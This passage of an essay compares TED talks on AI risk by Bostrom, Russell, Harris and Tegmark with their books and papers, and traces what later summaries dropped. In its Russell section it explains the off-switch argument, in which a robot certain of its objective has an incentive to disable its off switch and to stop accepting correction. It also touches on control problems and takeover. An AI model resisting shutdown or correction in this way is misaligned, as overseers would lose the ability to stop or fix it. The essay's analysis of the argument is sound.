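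Schwartz is also wrong to put warnings in his graveyard, because a successful warning prevents the future it describes. In his own example, the pandemic Gates warned about did come, so Gates's talk failed because too few people acted on it, not because he was wrong. Driverless cars, which Schwartz also put in the graveyard, have since come into use.

Morozov's complaint about politics is harder to dismiss. Bostrom described a set of technical problems and hardly mentioned the companies or governments that might build a superintelligence before anyone had solved those problems. Russell acknowledged that people's preferences conflict but left the matter for future work. The complaint is less fair to Harris, who talked about an arms race and unemployment, or to Tegmark, who wanted a ban on autonomous weapons.

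### Bostrom's lost "probably"

In the preface to *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that many of the book's points are "probably wrong" and apologises for all the words like "possibly" and "might". He kept a surprising number of these qualifications in his TED talk, telling the audience that nobody really knows when human-level AI will arrive, that a superintelligence would get its way "at least in some scenarios", and that his examples were cartoons.

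The more interesting losses appear when Bostrom's talk is compared with *A Difficult Topic* (Bostrom, 2015), a short essay he wrote for Edge the same year. The essay sets out his views in a few numbered sentences, so lack of space can't explain the differences.

| Subject | In the essay | On stage |
|---|---|---|
| When superintelligence might come | A broad range of dates, because there is little information | No date for superintelligence; a survey date for human-level AI, then "nobody really knows" |
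| From human level to superintelligence | Most likely quicker than getting to human level | "A few moments later" |
| "Human-level" AI | May not make much sense, depending on the design | A station that the train passes |
| Making it safe | Harder than people supposed, but might turn out easy or need no special effort | Difficult, with "no way around" it, but probably solvable |

The second row matters most. The experts in Bostrom's survey thought human-level AI was 25 or 35 years away, so another twenty years after that would still be "quicker". In his book, Bostrom considers takeoffs lasting from minutes to centuries. A viewer who remembers only the train has a much more extreme prediction in mind than the one in the essay, although Bostrom said on stage only that the train was "likely" to rush past.

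Bostrom also shortened the argument about brains. In a 2009 answer for Edge, he wrote that humans owe their position to their brains, which made possible complex societies and the accumulation of technical and scientific advances. On stage he mentioned that technology had accumulated, but moved quickly from small changes in the brain to intercontinental missiles. He hurried through the step where his comparison of Kanzi with Witten is weakest.

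Bostrom complained in the essay that people tend to reduce any complex new idea to "a familiar cliché". In the talk, he asked his audience to avoid "vivid Hollywood scenarios". Less than a minute later, according to Amara's timed transcript, he described the machine that sticks electrodes into people's faces.

### "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead"

Russell gave his audience a takeaway while making fun of the idea that a talk should have one. He called the coffee line "the high-value takeaway from this talk" and told people to repeat it to themselves three times a day.

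This slogan predates its use at TED. "The Off-Switch Game", a 2016 paper by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, had already quoted it and credited it to earlier work by Russell. Russell used it again in his slides for a 2020 lecture, next to a description of his formal model.

The line is a fair summary of one result in the paper, which is about a robot with no doubts about its objective. On stage, Russell said the failure "seems to be inevitable", but in the paper the robot only has an incentive to disable its off switch, with an exception if the person is perfectly rational. The model also includes no penalty for disabling the switch, though the researchers mention one as a possible complication. Tony Zador later objected to this omission.

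The slogan Russell asked people to remember contains none of the three principles promised in the talk's title, so it leaves out his solution entirely. In place of the proof, he made a joke about Greek symbols and gave the conclusion that "you are provably better off" with a machine built on those principles. He added that this was a very simple example and only a first step.

But the proof's most important condition is that the person makes sensible decisions, and Russell did not present this as a condition in his talk. It appears only in the robot's thoughts, when the robot assumes that a human will switch it off "only if I'm doing something wrong". Russell explained how much depends on the person's rationality only in response to Anderson's second question, about a minute and a half after the applause.

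In his talk, Russell said the robot "does not know" what people value. *Human Compatible*, his 2019 book, states the principle more carefully by saying that the machine is *initially* uncertain. This implies that the uncertainty may run out, and with it the machine's reason to accept correction.

A catchphrase can also lead people to the rest of an argument. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a LessWrong post based on the book, starts with the off switch and goes on to explain all three principles. It then wrongly says that Netflix follows them "quite well". The first principle allows a machine no objective except satisfying people's preferences, and Netflix also wants to keep its subscribers. Even someone with a whole book to draw on and no time limit can get the idea wrong.

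### A god and twelve futures

Harris had no book of his own on AI to shorten, but he had sources. Bostrom's book contains a similar calculation about a mind running a million times faster than a person's. Bostrom adds that the physical world would seem extremely slow to such a mind, so it would prefer to work with digital things. Harris's figure of 20,000 years of research in a week sounds so overwhelming because he left out this point about the physical world.

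Harris had tried out his ending in a 2015 essay for Edge, where he also suggested that people were building a god, but finished by wondering whether it could even be a good one. On stage, he turned this into an instruction to "make sure it's a god we can live with". That is a better last line, but it leaves out the doubt, even though Harris had just told the audience that he didn't know how anyone could do this.

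Tegmark had to cut the twelve futures in *Life 3.0* down to four for his talk. He goes through the drawbacks of each in the book, including those of living under a kindly superintelligence that leaves people with little to achieve. He mentioned hardly any drawbacks of a friendly AI in the talk.

He also simplified the alternatives to building superintelligence. The book describes several, including a surveillance state that bans the research and a "gatekeeper", a machine whose only job is to stop anyone from building another superintelligence. In the talk, the only one he mentioned was giving up on advanced technology, which he dismissed as suicide. The audience never heard that the book considers ways to keep useful technology without a superintelligence running everything.

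### What other people repeated

Most people who come across a talk see its summary first, and many never get further. The summaries lost more than the speakers did.

| Talk | Who repeated it | What they chose | What they lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | TED | "the last invention that humanity will ever need to make" | The condition that people can control it |
| Bostrom | Future of Life Institute | The train and Humanville Station | The difference between human-level AI and superintelligence, in its dates |
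| Bostrom | CSER | The train, and a long passage on what remains unsolved | The advice to solve the control problem in advance |
| Harris | TED | Machines that may treat us "the way we treat ants" | That we kill ants when they are in our way |
| Harris | Future of Life Institute | Ants, the three assumptions, the god | His admission that he had no solution |
| Russell | TED | "robots with uncertainty" | The off switch |

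The line about the last invention goes back to I. J. Good, who wrote it in 1965 on the condition that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Bostrom's book quotes Good in full. In his talk, Bostrom left out the condition, though he spent much of the remaining time explaining why it mattered. TED's summary of the talk also uses the line without the condition, which makes it sound like good news, before TED asks whether the machines will have values of their own. In March 2016, Aegis Dental Network's *What Happens When Our Computers are Smarter Than We Are* (2016) passed the summary on to dentists.

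TED's summary of Harris's talk begins, "Scared of superintelligent AI? You should be". The robotics site Robohub reposted that summary and added only the comment "A thoughtful, long-term view". Davey's post for the Future of Life Institute is much better. He kept the "if" before Harris's line about a god, so a reader can see that the conclusion depends on Harris's three assumptions. But he left out Harris's only recommendation, a Manhattan Project.

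In its description of Russell's talk, TED promised a way to prevent "the catastrophe of robotic takeover". The version on the site of his own Center for Human-Compatible AI is about making sure that very capable systems "are not used in ways we'd regret". That is milder, but it shifts the concern from machines with bad objectives to people who misuse machines. Both versions omit his example of a robot fetching coffee, and both say the robots will solve problems using "common sense, altruism and other human values". Russell had told the audience that by values he meant whatever people would prefer, not "goody-goody values", and that the robot wouldn't know what those preferences were.

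Both CSER, Jaan Tallinn's centre in Cambridge, and Peter Haas, writing for the Future of Life Institute, quoted the whole passage about the train, so they kept Bostrom's "probably", "maybe" and "likely". Haas's mistake about the dates was in his own summary. Long quotations mostly kept the arguments intact, but replacing twenty sentences with one distorted them.

### Caricatures on both sides

The time limit was just as hard on speakers who doubted the risk. Booch told his audience that he didn't have time to unpack all of Bostrom's argument, and the short version he gave them was wrong, so even a clear reply to it might not answer Bostrom.

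The slogans didn't start with TED. Khatchadourian wrote in 2015 that both sides of the debate "appeared in caricature", with headlines that promised either doom or a reprieve from it. He thought this happened because the debate had taken place on blogs and in the popular press instead of in academic journals. Long books contain slogans too. Khatchadourian quotes a line from Bostrom's book that describes humans as "like small children playing with a bomb". At least one LessWrong member thought Bostrom's talk contained more steps of reasoning than people expect from TED.

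The choice of analogy may matter more than the length of the talk. Judges and ministers dealing with something new often begin by asking what it resembles. In a 2023 review of metaphors for AI, the legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies and discussed what each might imply for policy. He also described cases in which an analogy had affected how governments regulated the internet.

It is less clear that a metaphor changes what ordinary people think. In a 2011 experiment, the psychologists Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a report about crime in an invented city. Those who read that crime was a "beast" were more likely to suggest tougher policing than those who read that it was a "virus". But Gerard Steen and colleagues found no such effect in similar experiments three years later. AI Impacts' small poll also gives little reason to think that the species comparison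 is especially powerful.

The images in these talks support different policies. The gorillas are a reason not to build a superintelligence at all, whereas King Midas is a reason to build it with a better objective. In Tegmark's rocket image, everyone is going and the only question is who will steer. Russell used the gorillas and Midas within two minutes of each other and said that he wanted to keep doing AI, so he clearly favoured building it with a better objective. A viewer who remembered only the gorillas could reasonably have concluded that it shouldn't be built.
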